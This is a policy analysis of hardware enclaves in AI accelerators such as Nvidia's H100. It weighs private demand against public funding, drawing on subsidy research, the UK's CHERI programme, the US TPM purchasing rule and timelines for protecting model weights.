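The H100's enclave grew out of a feature for protecting Hollywood films. Nvidia's GPUs could already decode a film into a reserved area of memory, and only the display hardware could send data out of that area. A few engineers realised that a similar barrier could hide a customer's computation from the machine's operator. They tried it first on the Ampere generation, which includes the A100. New firmware allowed only one security processor to move data out of the protected memory, and that processor encrypted everything it sent. This version kept data secret, but it didn't hide the customer's code or stop an attacker from altering the results. Microsoft let selected customers of its Azure cloud try it and report back.

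Nvidia's team wanted full protection in the H100 but asked for the necessary hardware late in the chip's development. Colleagues across the company found a way to include it anyway. Customers got early access in July 2023, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* dates the general release to 25 April 2024. That release protected only one GPU at a time, but Nvidia removed this limit with Blackwell.

No public programme appears to have paid directly for this work. Nvidia developed the early version with Microsoft, and Graviton, the 2018 research design that may have influenced it, came mainly from Microsoft's research laboratory. Taxpayers helped indirectly, because Nvidia claims the general US research tax credit and public grants supported some of the university research on CPU enclaves, which the H100's protection depends on. But no official seems to have asked for a GPU enclave, chosen its design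 or promised to buy it.

An agency could hardly have arranged the late change to the H100, because the chip might have been in production before the agency could write a solicitation and negotiate a contract.

### Who already buys enclaves

The best-known customer is Apple. Nvidia told investors in August that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, now uses Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing (NVIDIA, 2026). Apple has promised its users that even its own staff can't read those requests, so it has a commercial reason to buy the feature and care whether it works.

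Other examples come from the cloud companies that sell the service. Lugani and Haridas (2025) describe several of Google Cloud's customers in *How Confidential Computing lays the foundation for trusted AI*. Swift, which runs the messaging network banks use for international payments, was exploring a fraud detection model that banks could train together without showing one another their records. AiGenomix, a health company, used enclaves for genetic data about patients and pathogens. Google's own advertising business used them to match advertisers' customer lists. Google's H100 version was still in preview at the time, so most of this work probably ran on CPU enclaves. These examples show demand for confidential computing in general more than for protected accelerators.

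Enclaves could also help companies sell AI models, which gives vendors a commercial reason to protect weights. AIwire's *Nvidia Exec* (2024) reports that Nvidia's Ian Buck, speaking at a 2024 conference, described a market in which people and companies could sell their data, software or models without giving up their intellectual property. Each asset would stay in a secure container, and other parties would see only the output. A developer selling a model this way would need chips that keep its weights hidden. According to CNAS, leading AI developers have also said they need better physical security and confidential computing.

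It is unclear how much all these customers would pay. Nvidia's results don't separate the value of the enclave from the price of the chip, and the company cited the "overwhelming success" of the early version without giving sales figures. The executives at the 2024 conference also expected government to drive adoption, because White House orders on cybersecurity affect every large technology supplier. If they were right, some of the apparent private demand is a response to government rules.

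Demand has also had uneven results, leading Nvidia but not Google, Amazon or AMD to build an enclave into its accelerators. Supporters of the market can reply that the other three will follow if they start losing customers to Nvidia because they lack one.

### Public sums beside Nvidia's budget

In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, or about $53 million an hour. The previous quarter's revenue was $96.2 billion, about $44 million an hour, and the company spent $7.05 billion of that on research and development. The table compares these hourly rates with four of the public sums discussed so far, with pounds converted at about $1.33.

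| Public money | Time Nvidia takes to earn it | Time Nvidia takes to spend it on research |
|---|---|---|
| NSF centre for confidential computing, $9 million | 10 minutes | 3 hours |
| UK Hardware Security R&D Programme, £18 million | 27 minutes | 7 hours |
| UK purchase commitment for AI chips, £150 million | 4 hours | 2.6 days |
| US appropriation for chip research, $11 billion | 9 days | 142 days |

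Nvidia's research spending is also growing quickly. In the quarter to July it was $2.8 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase more than 100 times the size of the whole British programme. In the following quarter the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. A lack of money therefore would not explain any failure by Nvidia to build a tamper-resistant enclave.

This is a strong argument against giving Nvidia grants, but Nvidia still might not do the work unaided. Other projects may be more profitable, and Nvidia bears little of the damage when someone steals a customer's model.

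£18 million is a lot of money for smaller companies. The UK government argues that market forces alone are unlikely to turn Britain's research strengths into large hardware companies, which need patient investors and somewhere to test prototypes. That is a reason to help start-ups grow in Britain, but it doesn't show that the market will supply too little security.

### The fear of hidden access

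Buyers may trust a chip less if a government helped to design its security. As a precedent, critics most often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government split a copy of the key between two agencies. Investigators with legal authorisation could combine the halves and listen to a call.

Each Clipper chip sent a block of data with the call that identified the chip and contained the call's encryption key in a form that only investigators could unlock. The receiving chip would not operate unless the block passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the check was only 16 bits long, so a user could try random blocks until a fake one passed, which would take about 65,000 tries on average. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators couldn't unlock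 it. Determined criminals could therefore evade the scheme, which still alarmed honest users. To create a market, the government ordered thousands of telephones containing the chip, but few private customers wanted them, and officials gave up on the plan within a few years.

In August 2025, some American politicians wanted chips that the government could locate or disable. Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to find and would damage trust in American technology. It did not object to monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to use.

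Nvidia issued its denial after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (Kicevski, 2025) reports that the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, asked about the H20, a chip that the US had just allowed Nvidia to sell in China again. Neither source presents evidence of a backdoor. But a vendor can't easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no backdoor, so even a false accusation can reduce its sales.

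An enclave is close to the opposite of a backdoor, because it keeps people out. Nvidia, which sells enclaves, didn't criticise them in its statement. But customers have to trust whoever controls an enclave's firmware. An H100 in protected mode runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Before sending secrets, a customer compares the chip's measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes, and uses an Nvidia service to check that the company hasn't revoked the chip's certificate. If a government forced Nvidia to sign firmware that leaked data and to publish matching reference values, the chip would still pass these checks.

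This weakness exists with or without public money, but a government contract to write the firmware would give foreign buyers a reason to suspect that someone had exploited it. They would struggle to rule that out by inspection. Gu and colleagues call Nvidia's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

The seriousness of the concern depends on what the government pays for. Published attacks on an enclave should increase trust, because anyone can read the results and check the fix. Nvidia itself lists independent validation among the right ways to secure a product. Classified anti-tamper technology and policies that bundle an enclave with location checks or remote disabling are more likely to cause suspicion. CNAS argues that a well-designed mechanism could let an outsider verify how someone uses a chip without secret surveillance. That may be technically correct, but foreign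 buyers would still need to be convinced.

Nvidia's position has since become less clear. Its November 2026 plan would require many foreign cloud companies to install software that can report a chip's location, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers should choose such tools freely. The company evidently accepts some loss of trust to keep access to a market.

### Would companies have done the work anyway?

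A subsidy for research that a company had already planned produces no additional research, and the prospect of one can delay the work. A vendor that is ready to add tamper sensors to its next chip may hold them back if it expects the government to start paying for them a year later.

Economists can't measure a subsidy's effect simply by comparing companies that receive one with companies that don't, because stronger companies are more likely to apply and to win. The better studies compare nearly identical companies on either side of the cut-off for receiving one, a method called regression discontinuity. Three of the four studies below use it.

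Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Elias Einiö and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, studied what happened after the British government extended its generous research tax relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones in 2008, partly by doubling the limit on a company's assets from €43 million to €86 million. They examined about 5,900 companies with assets between €61 million and €111 million. Those just below the new limit roughly doubled their research spending compared with those just above it, and their patents rose by about 60 per cent. The increase in patents suggests that companies did more research and didn't merely relabel other spending to claim the relief.

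That is strong evidence that subsidies can make a difference. But the economists attributed the size of the effect partly to the trouble companies of this size have borrowing. Nvidia is unlikely to have that problem, since it earns the equivalent of the €86 million asset limit in about two hours.

*Financing Innovation* (2017), by Sabrina Howell, studied several thousand small companies that applied for grants from the US Energy Department's SBIR programme between 1983 and 2013. It compared applicants that officials ranked just above the funding line in each competition with those just below it. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent and increased its patents, weighted by how often others cited them, by at least 30 per cent. The money let companies build prototypes that investors could judge. It helped most where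 companies were short of finance, and a second grant of up to $1 million had much less effect.

The case for small awards is stronger for a start-up that makes tamper sensors or attestation software than for an established chip vendor, which doesn't need a prototype to attract investors.

Howell returned to the subject with Jason Rathje and others in *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2021), which compares two kinds of Air Force award for small companies. Officials asked for a particular technology in conventional competitions, while in open ones companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. Using rankings of several thousand proposals, mostly from 2017 to 2019, they found that an open award raised a company's chance of attracting venture capital by roughly 5 percentage points and its chance of winning other defence contracts by 7 or 8 points. Conventional awards had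 no measurable effect on either, though they helped companies win more awards from the same programme.

A call for better enclaves would resemble a conventional competition, because officials would name the technology in advance. That should worry anyone who wants to fund enclaves through SBIR. But the researchers measured investment, patents and later contracts, not whether the Air Force got the technology it had asked for, which would matter most to a government that wanted an enclave. Open competitions also attracted younger companies, which may explain part of the difference in results.

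*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, includes larger companies. It uses data on 26 industries in 26 wealthy countries, and on about 12,500 French companies of many sizes. Governments may fund industries that were about to grow anyway, so the economists relied on changes in military research budgets, which often follow wars and political shifts. They predicted each industry's extra funding from the country's total military research budget and the share that industry usually receives. When public funding rose by 10 per cent, companies increased their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent on average, so public money attracted private money instead of replacing it.

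This study is the best evidence against leaving everything to vendors, because it isn't limited to small companies. It can't be applied directly to Nvidia, though, because it relates percentage changes in government support to percentage changes in a company's own research spending. Nvidia spends about $28 billion a year on research at its current rate. If it also received $28 million from the government, a 10 per cent increase in that support would be $2.8 million, and the study's average would imply that Nvidia responded by spending another $1.4 billion, which is unrealistic. The result is more useful for industries in which government already pays for a substantial share of research.

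None of the four studies measured how a subsidy affects a company that dominates its market, has more cash than it can use and is short mainly of experienced engineers. For such a company, it matters whether public support changes the kind of research it does, but the studies mostly measured how much research companies did. Their results favour supporting small companies and open-ended ideas, and give little reason to subsidise Nvidia.

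### What private customers don't pay for

The main weakness in the case for vendors is that most customers buy enclaves for privacy and compliance. A bank, for example, wants to show its regulator that a cloud provider's staff couldn't read its records during normal operation, and a hospital wants to share patient data legally. An enclave that blocks the host's software and produces a signed attestation report largely meets both needs, even if a foreign intelligence service could defeat it with enough time and equipment.

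Nvidia left the H100's main memory unencrypted, which lets the GPU use it at full speed. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and Nvidia considered it safe from common physical attack tools such as interposers, devices placed between components to record the signals that pass between them. That judgement may be reasonable for a customer such as a bank, but a state attacker is not limited to common tools. CNAS notes that vendors don't usually design commercial security hardware to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

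A single break-in can also do more harm to a model's developer than to a bank. An attacker who breaks into one of a bank's servers gets the records on that server, whereas breaking into one server or rack running a frontier model may yield the complete weights. The developer may also run copies in thousands of places. Protection that is good enough for each bank can therefore be too weak for the developer.

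Of all private customers, AI developers have the needs closest to a government's, and they buy enough chips to influence what vendors build. So far they haven't required enclaves in the chips they buy. Anthropic uses some accelerators that lack enclaves, and OpenAI has agreed to buy such chips, presumably because both companies cared more about getting enough computing power. As long as chips are scarce, a vendor can sell everything it makes without adding the protection its largest customers say they need.

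## What earlier public programmes for secure processors achieved

Britain has paid chip companies to build security that few of their customers asked for. Its Digital Security by Design programme supported the processor technology CHERI from 2019 to 2025, and engineers had a working prototype by early 2022. But in September 2026, the start-up that made the first commercial CHERI chips reported orders of only a little over £2 million. Those chips were far smaller than the processors the programme had set out to change.

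The fullest account is the *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body in charge of the programme.

### How CHERI protects memory

A program finds its data with pointers, which are numbers that give locations in memory. An ordinary processor doesn't check whether a pointer leads where the programmer intended. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name and someone enters 40. If the program doesn't check the length, it writes the extra 24 bytes over whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes well may be able to take control. Errors of this kind account for around 70 per cent of reported software vulnerabilities, according to UKRI's evaluation.

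CHERI replaces each pointer with a "capability". A capability carries limits on which memory the program may use and what it may do there, and the hardware protects those limits from tampering (OpenTitan, 2026). In the example, the processor would stop the program at the 17th byte. Programmers can also use capabilities to divide a program into compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one can't easily reach the others.

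CHERI is not an enclave, since whoever runs the machine can still read its memory. But UKRI's *Digital security by design* describes two university projects in the programme that explored related ideas. CAP-TEE studied capabilities alongside trusted execution, and CAPcelerate studied how to apply capabilities to systems with accelerators, including AI accelerators. Neither project led to any of the programme's three hardware products, which were all test boards for ordinary processors.

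### A deadlock between hardware and software

In 2019, nobody sold a CHERI chip, although researchers at the University of Cambridge had worked on CHERI for about ten years. DARPA had supported them since 2010, and Arm, the British company whose processor designs most phones use, had worked with them since 2014.

The government blamed a deadlock between hardware makers and software developers. Hardware makers wouldn't build a processor that had no software, because nobody would buy it, and developers wouldn't write software for a processor that didn't exist. Customers could have broken the deadlock by demanding safer chips, but most didn't know about the risk. A company that moved first would pay the full cost and gain little until others followed.

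The programme was meant to get both sides to act at the same time. The government put in £70 million and expected at least £117 million from industry. UKRI's website records another £13.5 million added during the programme.

This problem is milder for enclaves in AI accelerators. Nvidia's enclave can run existing AI software, though developers have to tune it to avoid losing speed. A vendor that adds an enclave doesn't have to wait for the industry to rewrite its programs. It mainly lacks customers who insist on the feature, and the British programme had much less success in finding customers than in building hardware.

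### What the money bought

| Work | Public money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype processor, led by Arm | £37.5 million | The Morello board |
| Demonstrations by businesses | £11.8 million | Six projects, in fields such as cars and e-commerce |
| University research | £9.6 million | Nine projects |
| Software and programming tools | £8.2 million | 20 projects |
| Social science research | £3.6 million | A centre studying barriers to adoption |
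| Trials of the technology | £1.8 million | 51 companies in six groups |

These sums come from UKRI's evaluation, which gives no separate total for some smaller test boards that the programme paid for later. Just over half of the money in the table went to the Arm project, whose academic partners were Cambridge and the University of Edinburgh. Work began in October 2019. The programme agreed to a nine-month delay early in the pandemic, and the first announcements of the finished board came in early 2022. Chip shortages then threatened the supply of boards to the other projects, which needed them to test their software properly.

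Morello had a full-sized processor, powerful enough in principle for phones, computers and servers, but it was a research prototype and Arm didn't turn it into a product. Companies in the trials used it to test their own software. Early participants struggled with the instructions, but the average rating for ease of use rose from 5.9 out of 10 in the first group to 8 in the third. Engineers on the funded projects found they typically had to change less than 0.1 per cent of a program's code to run it on CHERI.

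The programme's target was for 200 companies to evaluate the board favourably by 2025. RSM concluded that the programme had almost certainly missed it, since fewer than 200 businesses had taken part. In a survey of people who had used the technology, 80 per cent viewed the board favourably for future products, but the survey was very small. A related question had 14 respondents, six of them businesses.

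Small companies also had few chances to work with large ones, which they needed as customers if anyone was to use their tools. Only one of the 20 software projects brought the two together. The funded projects produced 31 pieces of software, but nobody had commercialised any of them when RSM finished its work in July 2025.

### Counting private investment

The programme's most impressive figure is its £238 million of private investment, about double the target. UKRI counts three kinds of spending towards it.

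| Kind of investment | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | £4.4 million | Companies' agreed share of the cost of funded projects |
| Accompanying | £102 million | Extra spending on the funded work, mostly by Arm on Morello |
| Aligned | £132 million | Companies' separate research on related technology |

Without the aligned spending, the total falls to about £107 million, below the £117 million target. UKRI includes the aligned spending because it believes the programme prompted the research. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplied much of the money, and they might have done some of the work anyway. The category also includes £1.7 million to £2.8 million for the time that people who received Morello boards spent using them, which UKRI estimated by multiplying 540 months of work by a typical software developer's pay. The total could also be too low, because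 several companies known to have invested would not say how much.

UKRI's website gives an even higher figure of £270 million for "industry co-investments". The most likely explanation is that this includes public money. The evaluation lists almost £30 million from other parts of government, half of it from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Adding this to the private investment gives about £269 million. Neither source confirms this explanation, but if it is right, the website's label is misleading.

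Arm's spending is the most convincing part of the total. The company supplied most of the £102 million, so it must have put more into Morello than the government's £37.5 million. A matched grant can therefore persuade a large chip designer to spend heavily on a secure prototype, though this grant did not persuade Arm to sell one.

The programme also had a target of £800 million in private research investment by 2027. Four companies expected to invest another £190 million, which would bring the total to only about £429 million.

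### Why phones gave way to small devices

The original plan was for Arm to put CHERI into a reference design, a template that chipmakers use for their own products. If at least one major operating system then supported it, CHERI would reach a huge market. By 2025, RSM judged this unlikely in the medium term.

The technology worked, but the main obstacle was the amount of existing software to update. Changing 0.1 per cent of the code in an operating system of, say, 50 million lines means changing 50,000 lines. Engineers would have to find each one, change it and test the result, and many of the companies that write apps would have to do the same. RSM found that nobody would take this on unless a major supplier of phones or software demanded it.

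CHERI also takes up designers' time, and it needs chip space that could be used for features customers have asked for. Arm says it is still interested, and it is designing its own method of separating software into compartments to be compatible with CHERI. But Arm hasn't committed to using CHERI in its mainstream designs.

This experience applies directly to AI accelerators, even though an enclave needs fewer software changes. Tamper protection for a GPU also has to compete for space and designers. A successful prototype shows that the feature works, but it doesn't make customers prefer it to extra speed.

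In September 2022, Microsoft announced that it had adapted CHERI for a different market: microcontrollers, which are small, cheap processors that each run a single device, such as a sensor or a piece of medical equipment. Microsoft's version, CHERIoT, uses RISC-V, an open processor standard. A company that makes such a device often controls all the software on it, so it can adopt CHERI without waiting for the makers of phone operating systems.

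In August 2023 officials changed course to support this work, giving a grant to lowRISC, the non-profit behind OpenTitan, to build RISC-V test boards. One of them, the Sonata, cost about £340, while Morello boards were too expensive to distribute widely. The last group of companies in the trials used the Sonata, and all of them planned to keep working with it. A programme that had committed all its money to Arm's original route couldn't have made this change.

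### How much credit the programme deserves

RSM had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure what would have happened without the programme. It had agreed with UKRI at the start that there were too few projects for a statistical comparison. People it interviewed had also said that the industry would not produce such hardware on its own, and RSM accepted this as a reason not to look for a comparison group. The interviewees may have been right, but a comparison group would have been the way to test their claim.

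RSM set out the steps that should lead from funding to results and checked whether each had happened. It relied largely on programme documents and interviews. In the final round it interviewed 25 people, of whom 21 had received awards and only two were outside experts. Award recipients know the technology well, but they also have a reason to praise the programme that funded them.

Microsoft's microcontroller shows how hard it is to assign credit to public programmes. The company did the early work without a grant, so public money wasn't essential to its decision. But it was building on research that DARPA had supported since 2010, and it was already involved in the British programme. Without that programme, Microsoft might have done the same work later or not at all.

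Some of the programme's other results are also weaker than they look. It created 405 jobs against a target of 100, but RSM couldn't tell how many of these people would otherwise have found similar work. It also counted 54 degrees against a target of 30 PhDs and MPhils, but 31 of the 54 were master's degrees, and some of the students had not yet finished. RSM found no effect on cyber attacks, because no CHERI product was on the market.

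The evidence is strongest for Morello. Arm built it, researchers formally verified the design, and dozens of companies tried it. This is good evidence that public money can help turn a university design into working hardware, but the evaluation supports few conclusions about adoption.

### CHERI chips in late 2026

SCI Semiconductor, a start-up based in Sheffield, has come closest to selling CHERI chips in volume. It was founded to commercialise CHERIoT and calls its chip range ICENI. In an April 2025 press release, it promised a commercial chip in the second half of that year (The Manila Times, 2025). That November, one of its staff wrote on the open-source project's website that the first chips were still on their way back from the factory and that mass production would begin in 2026 (CHERIoT, 2025). In March 2026 an SCI co-founder showed a chip from the first batch in *ICENI on a development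 board* (CHERIoT, 2026). It runs at up to 250 megahertz, which is easily fast enough to control a device but far too slow for a large AI model.

Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reports that by September SCI had raised £5 million from investors to increase production. It had also won government contracts worth £7.7 million, alongside its £2 million of orders. If these company figures are right, the government contracts were still worth almost four times as much as the orders, some of which may also have come from the public sector. In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the chips as under development. SCI evidently has working chips and some customers, but it isn't clear how many chips it has delivered.

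The Sonata boards are easier to buy and, according to CHERIoT, are available from the electronics distributor Mouser. They contain reprogrammable chips that imitate a CHERIoT processor, so they are useful for developing a product but not for mass-producing one. Two other companies have announced CHERI processors. Codasip presented what it called the first commercial version in October 2023, but customers still couldn't buy it in mid-2025. Secqai, which gave up a business based on quantum encryption to work on CHERI, had not released a product by then either.

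CHERI could eventually reach AI data centres through OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust that Google helped to create. In July 2026, OpenTitan announced that its next design, Earl Grey 2, would include CHERI as an option. Customers with already certified software can leave it switched off and avoid the rewriting that put off phone makers. In a server, CHERI would make the root of trust harder to attack, which would help with attestation, but it would not make the GPU's own memory any safer.

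### Moving from grants to customers

The British government has continued to support CHERI since the programme ended. Public bodies committed £21 million in November 2025, and CHERI may also receive some of the new £18 million hardware security programme. DSIT is also paying the consultancy PA to get the technology into working infrastructure. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*, by PA's Ravishankar (2026), describes the progress of this work up to March 2026.

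PA began in July 2025 by assessing seven sectors. It identified 25 high-risk systems in which memory errors could do serious damage, and chose six as the best early uses for CHERI. It then spoke to more than 30 organisations and collected 15 signed letters of support. By March it had detailed plans for four projects, which were due to start in April:

- a device that stops data from leaking between a secure computer and its display
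- a module that protects navigation and timing systems used in defence
- controllers that let the electricity grid adjust demand in homes and businesses
- a safer version of existing equipment that monitors and controls local power networks

PA wants all four to reach technology readiness level 8, at which a complete system has passed its tests and is ready to use. The programme is due to run until March 2030. Ravishankar gives no budget for it. A letter of support doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything. SCI is also a core supplier to a government scheme that Tech.eu calls the Accelerated CHERI Adoption Programme, which may be the same programme.

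The planned projects do not involve AI, but PA's early experience is useful for anyone trying to sell a security feature. Ravishankar reports that organisations commit more readily when they already have a date for replacing equipment or signing a contract, and that suppliers invest more readily when several buyers ask for the same thing. PA has an interest in showing that its coordination works, but these observations fit Arm's experience of having a working prototype and no large customer asking for it. Combining demand should be easier for AI accelerators, because a few cloud companies and AI developers buy so many of them.

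### Two American approaches

In the US, DARPA's SSITH programme supported research on more secure processors, then invited the public to attack its designs through a bug bounty. The Defense Department also used its purchasing power, requiring from 2007 that its new computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that protects encryption keys and helps check which software a computer has started.

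SSITH is the better model for testing an enclave because its bounty paid people to prove that a design was unsafe. In Britain's trials, companies mostly assessed whether CHERI was useful and easy to work with. But a bounty works best for attacks that people can attempt over a network. To test resistance to physical tampering, a government would have to give attackers the hardware and suitable laboratory equipment. If nobody claims the reward, it may just have been too small. SSITH also can't show that a vendor such as Nvidia would adopt a design that survived.

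The TPM rule addressed the problem that Britain's programme left unsolved by requiring computer makers to include the chip if they wanted to sell to the department. The rule could work immediately only because such chips already existed. Like a purchase commitment, it suits features that vendors already know how to build.

Adding a TPM is also much simpler than adding an enclave to an accelerator. A computer maker can buy the TPM as a separate part and fit it to the circuit board, while a GPU's enclave must be built into the chip itself. A security chip can go unused after it is bought, so a government that required enclaves in the accelerators it buys would also have to require its suppliers to switch them on.

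The table sets the three cases side by side. A dash means no confirmed figure.

| | Digital Security by Design | SSITH | TPM purchasing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | £70 million at first, £13.5 million added later | — | No separate figure; any cost is part of the computers' price |
| Instrument | Grants, with matching money from industry | Research funding and a public bug bounty | A condition on purchases |
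| Time to prototype | A little over two years from the start of Arm's project | — | None needed |
| Time to product | About seven years to the first reported orders | — | None needed |
| Adoption | Early orders for microcontrollers; none in mainstream Arm designs | — | Compulsory in the department's new computers; effect on other buyers — |

Counted from 2010, when DARPA started to support CHERI, the British prototype took about 12 years and the first commercial chips about 16. A government that funds a new enclave design from the beginning should expect times closer to these than to Arm's two years, unless a vendor has already done much of the research.

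The people RSM interviewed for its final report had come to see government as the most important outside influence on projects like theirs, and they mentioned regulation, standards and purchasing most often. Most had benefited from grants, but one said the technology's future depended on policy and procurement rather than on more funding alone. They were wary of a rule that named CHERI, and thought it more realistic for the government to define what memory-safe hardware must do and let CHERI compete to meet that standard. For enclaves, officials could write such a standard during the research, so that vendors already know what the government will buy when they have a working prototype.

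## How much time could incentives save?

A security feature that needs a new chip might take four years to reach customers, and incentives could plausibly cut that to three. Public money can speed up research, specification and testing, but it can't make a factory produce a chip much faster or reopen a design once engineers have frozen its features ahead of tape-out. Some protections don't need a new chip and could be ready sooner.

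### From idea to running data centre

Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, so the evidence comes from several products and some of it is rough. *Part II* of the ARIA-commissioned study of hardware guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most useful estimates. It examines a processor that checks how people use an AI chip. This processor isn't an enclave, but a vendor would have to fit either one into the same product cycle. *Part II* repeats an estimate from unnamed sources that a major change in a chip's architecture takes three years from design to rollout.

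Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, show how long the last part of that process takes. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026 and began production shipments in the quarter that ended on 25 October, roughly seven to ten months later. The design was presumably finished by January, so manufacturing, assembly and testing probably took most of that time.

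A chip may go on sale before its enclave works. The H100 reached the market in late 2022, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the confidential computing company Edgeless Systems. The enclave's general release came about 17 months later, in April 2024. In the meantime NVIDIA had to write secure firmware, add protected paths to its driver and set up attestation. The next generation, Blackwell, had a delay too. Data centres were already running Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, when NVIDIA (2025) updated their firmware to enable an enclave mode for one GPU at a time.

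In the table, a dash means no confirmed figure.

| Stage | Evidence on duration | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 40 person-years for a small, open security processor | Grants and contracts |
| Specification | — | Funding, or a standard that vendors accept |
| Design and verification | About three years from design to rollout, including the next two stages | Funding, but only in part |
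| Tape-out and fabrication | Seven to ten months for Rubin, including some testing | Neither money nor rules, to any great extent |
| Testing and certification | — | Paid laboratories; rules that accept tests of prototypes |
| Software support | About 17 months after sale for the H100 | More engineers, or a buyer who insists |
| Installation | 2.7 to 3.9 years before new chips displace old ones from frontier work | Conditions on purchases |

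Design and verification is the longest stage that money could in principle shorten, but Nvidia is short of engineers, not money. A government would probably save more time by paying someone else to prepare parts that a vendor can reuse. A team of 20 could finish Petrie and Aarne's security processor in six months to two years if the work could be split efficiently among them. A vendor would then have a design that outsiders had checked, though its own engineers would still have to connect it to the rest of the chip.

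Petrie and Aarne estimate that installation would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. That includes one to four years to get a change into all leading accelerator designs, plus the time older chips take to drop out of frontier development. The estimate applies when nearly every chip must have the new processor, because a developer could evade checks by using old chips. A developer protecting its weights can act sooner by moving its most valuable model to the first protected machines. But it still has to keep every copy of that model on them, and old chips stay in demand. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2026 agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, Observer reports.

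### Adding protection to existing machines

A firmware update is the quickest way to change hardware already in data centres, as Nvidia showed with its partial enclave for Ampere chips. But the vendor has to sign the code, and an attacker with physical access may be able to get round the signature check. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs the chip's voltage while it verifies the signature, so it accepts unauthorised firmware.

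Engineers can also fit new parts around the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think an outside team with $10 million to $100 million could develop their whole system, and that it could be in use within two to four years if it proved easy to fit to existing machines. Otherwise it would have to wait for vendors to build it into new chips.

| Missing feature | What engineers could add to existing machines | What needs new silicon |
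|---|---|---|
| Tamper protection | A case with sensors around a server or rack | Encrypted GPU memory; sensors inside the chip package |
| Side-channel defences | Constant response times in software; shielded racks | Circuits that give off less information |
| Enclaves across a cluster | Network cards that encrypt traffic between servers | Encryption on direct links between accelerators |
| Common attestation | Firmware and key servers that use one format | A built-in identity key, if the chip has none |

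The case around the server looks especially quick to develop if it only has to show evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a team could adapt existing methods for this in 2 to 10 person-years and have results ready to use within one to three years. Such a case works for checking compliance with a treaty, because an inspector can discover the damage and impose a penalty. It is much less useful for protecting model weights, since the owner can't get a stolen copy back. Protecting weights requires a case that erases the keys before the attacker reaches them, which is harder to build.

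Petrie and Aarne gave such tamper resistance a lower priority because they expected companies to develop it commercially to protect model weights. If they are right, a subsidy would mainly make this happen sooner.

Software can sometimes replace a hardware feature. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, warns that an attacker could combine several individually authorised operations to get data out of an accelerator. A chip could block this by checking the sequence of tasks it receives, as a research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, a developer could merge many operations into a few large programs, verify that no program or combination of programs leaks data, and run nothing else. This doesn't require the vendor's help, but it makes the developer's software more complex.

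A data center can also provide some of the protection that its chips lack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites designed to run finished models at SL5, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. These sites would have limited connectivity and fixed software, which a company that updates its products every few weeks would find hard to accept.

### An illustrative calculation

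Suppose a vendor wants to add a tamper-resistant enclave to a new accelerator, and a government pays to settle the specification early and to run certification at the same time as the vendor's own tests. The durations in this example are illustrative.

| Stage | Without incentives | With incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Research and specification | 12 months | 4 months |
| Design and verification | 18 months | 18 months |
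| Tape-out and fabrication | 9 months | 9 months |
| Testing and certification | 9 months | 5 months |
| Total | 48 months | 36 months |

Some of these numbers agree with the evidence. Without incentives, the last three stages take 36 months, which matches the three years that Petrie and Aarne report from design to rollout. The nine months for fabrication are close to Rubin's seven to ten, though Rubin's figure probably includes some testing. There is no comparable evidence for the 12 months of research and specification or for the size of either saving.

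Incentives could plausibly save eight months on the specification, because nobody would have to start from nothing. Thiergart and colleagues already list the features an accelerator needs for SL5, including a hardware identity, memory that the host can't read, encrypted links and tamper protection. An agency could turn that list into detailed requirements. But the task force wrote the list without waiting for a government programme, so developers and vendors might settle part of the specification by themselves.

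The example leaves out software. If the enclave's software took as long as the H100's, customers would wait another 17 months after the chip went on sale. The total would be 65 months without incentives and 53 with them. Nvidia's first enclave reportedly took a similar time, about five years from the start of research to general release.

Finishing the software by the day the chip goes on sale would therefore save 17 months, more than the early specification and parallel certification together. The H100 may be an unusually bad case, because its enclave was a late addition to the design. Still, extra engineers can start work on the software before the chip comes back from the factory, using simulated hardware. A government with a purchase commitment could encourage this by making the final payment depend on a working enclave, not just on delivery.

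### The cost of missing a design freeze

On a yearly product cycle, a feature that misses one freeze waits 12 months for the next chip. In the example, this would turn 36 months back into 48 and cancel the time saved by the incentives. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise AI developers to talk to vendors while engineers are still planning a chip's architecture. Once a chip is on sale, a buyer can only accept or reject it.

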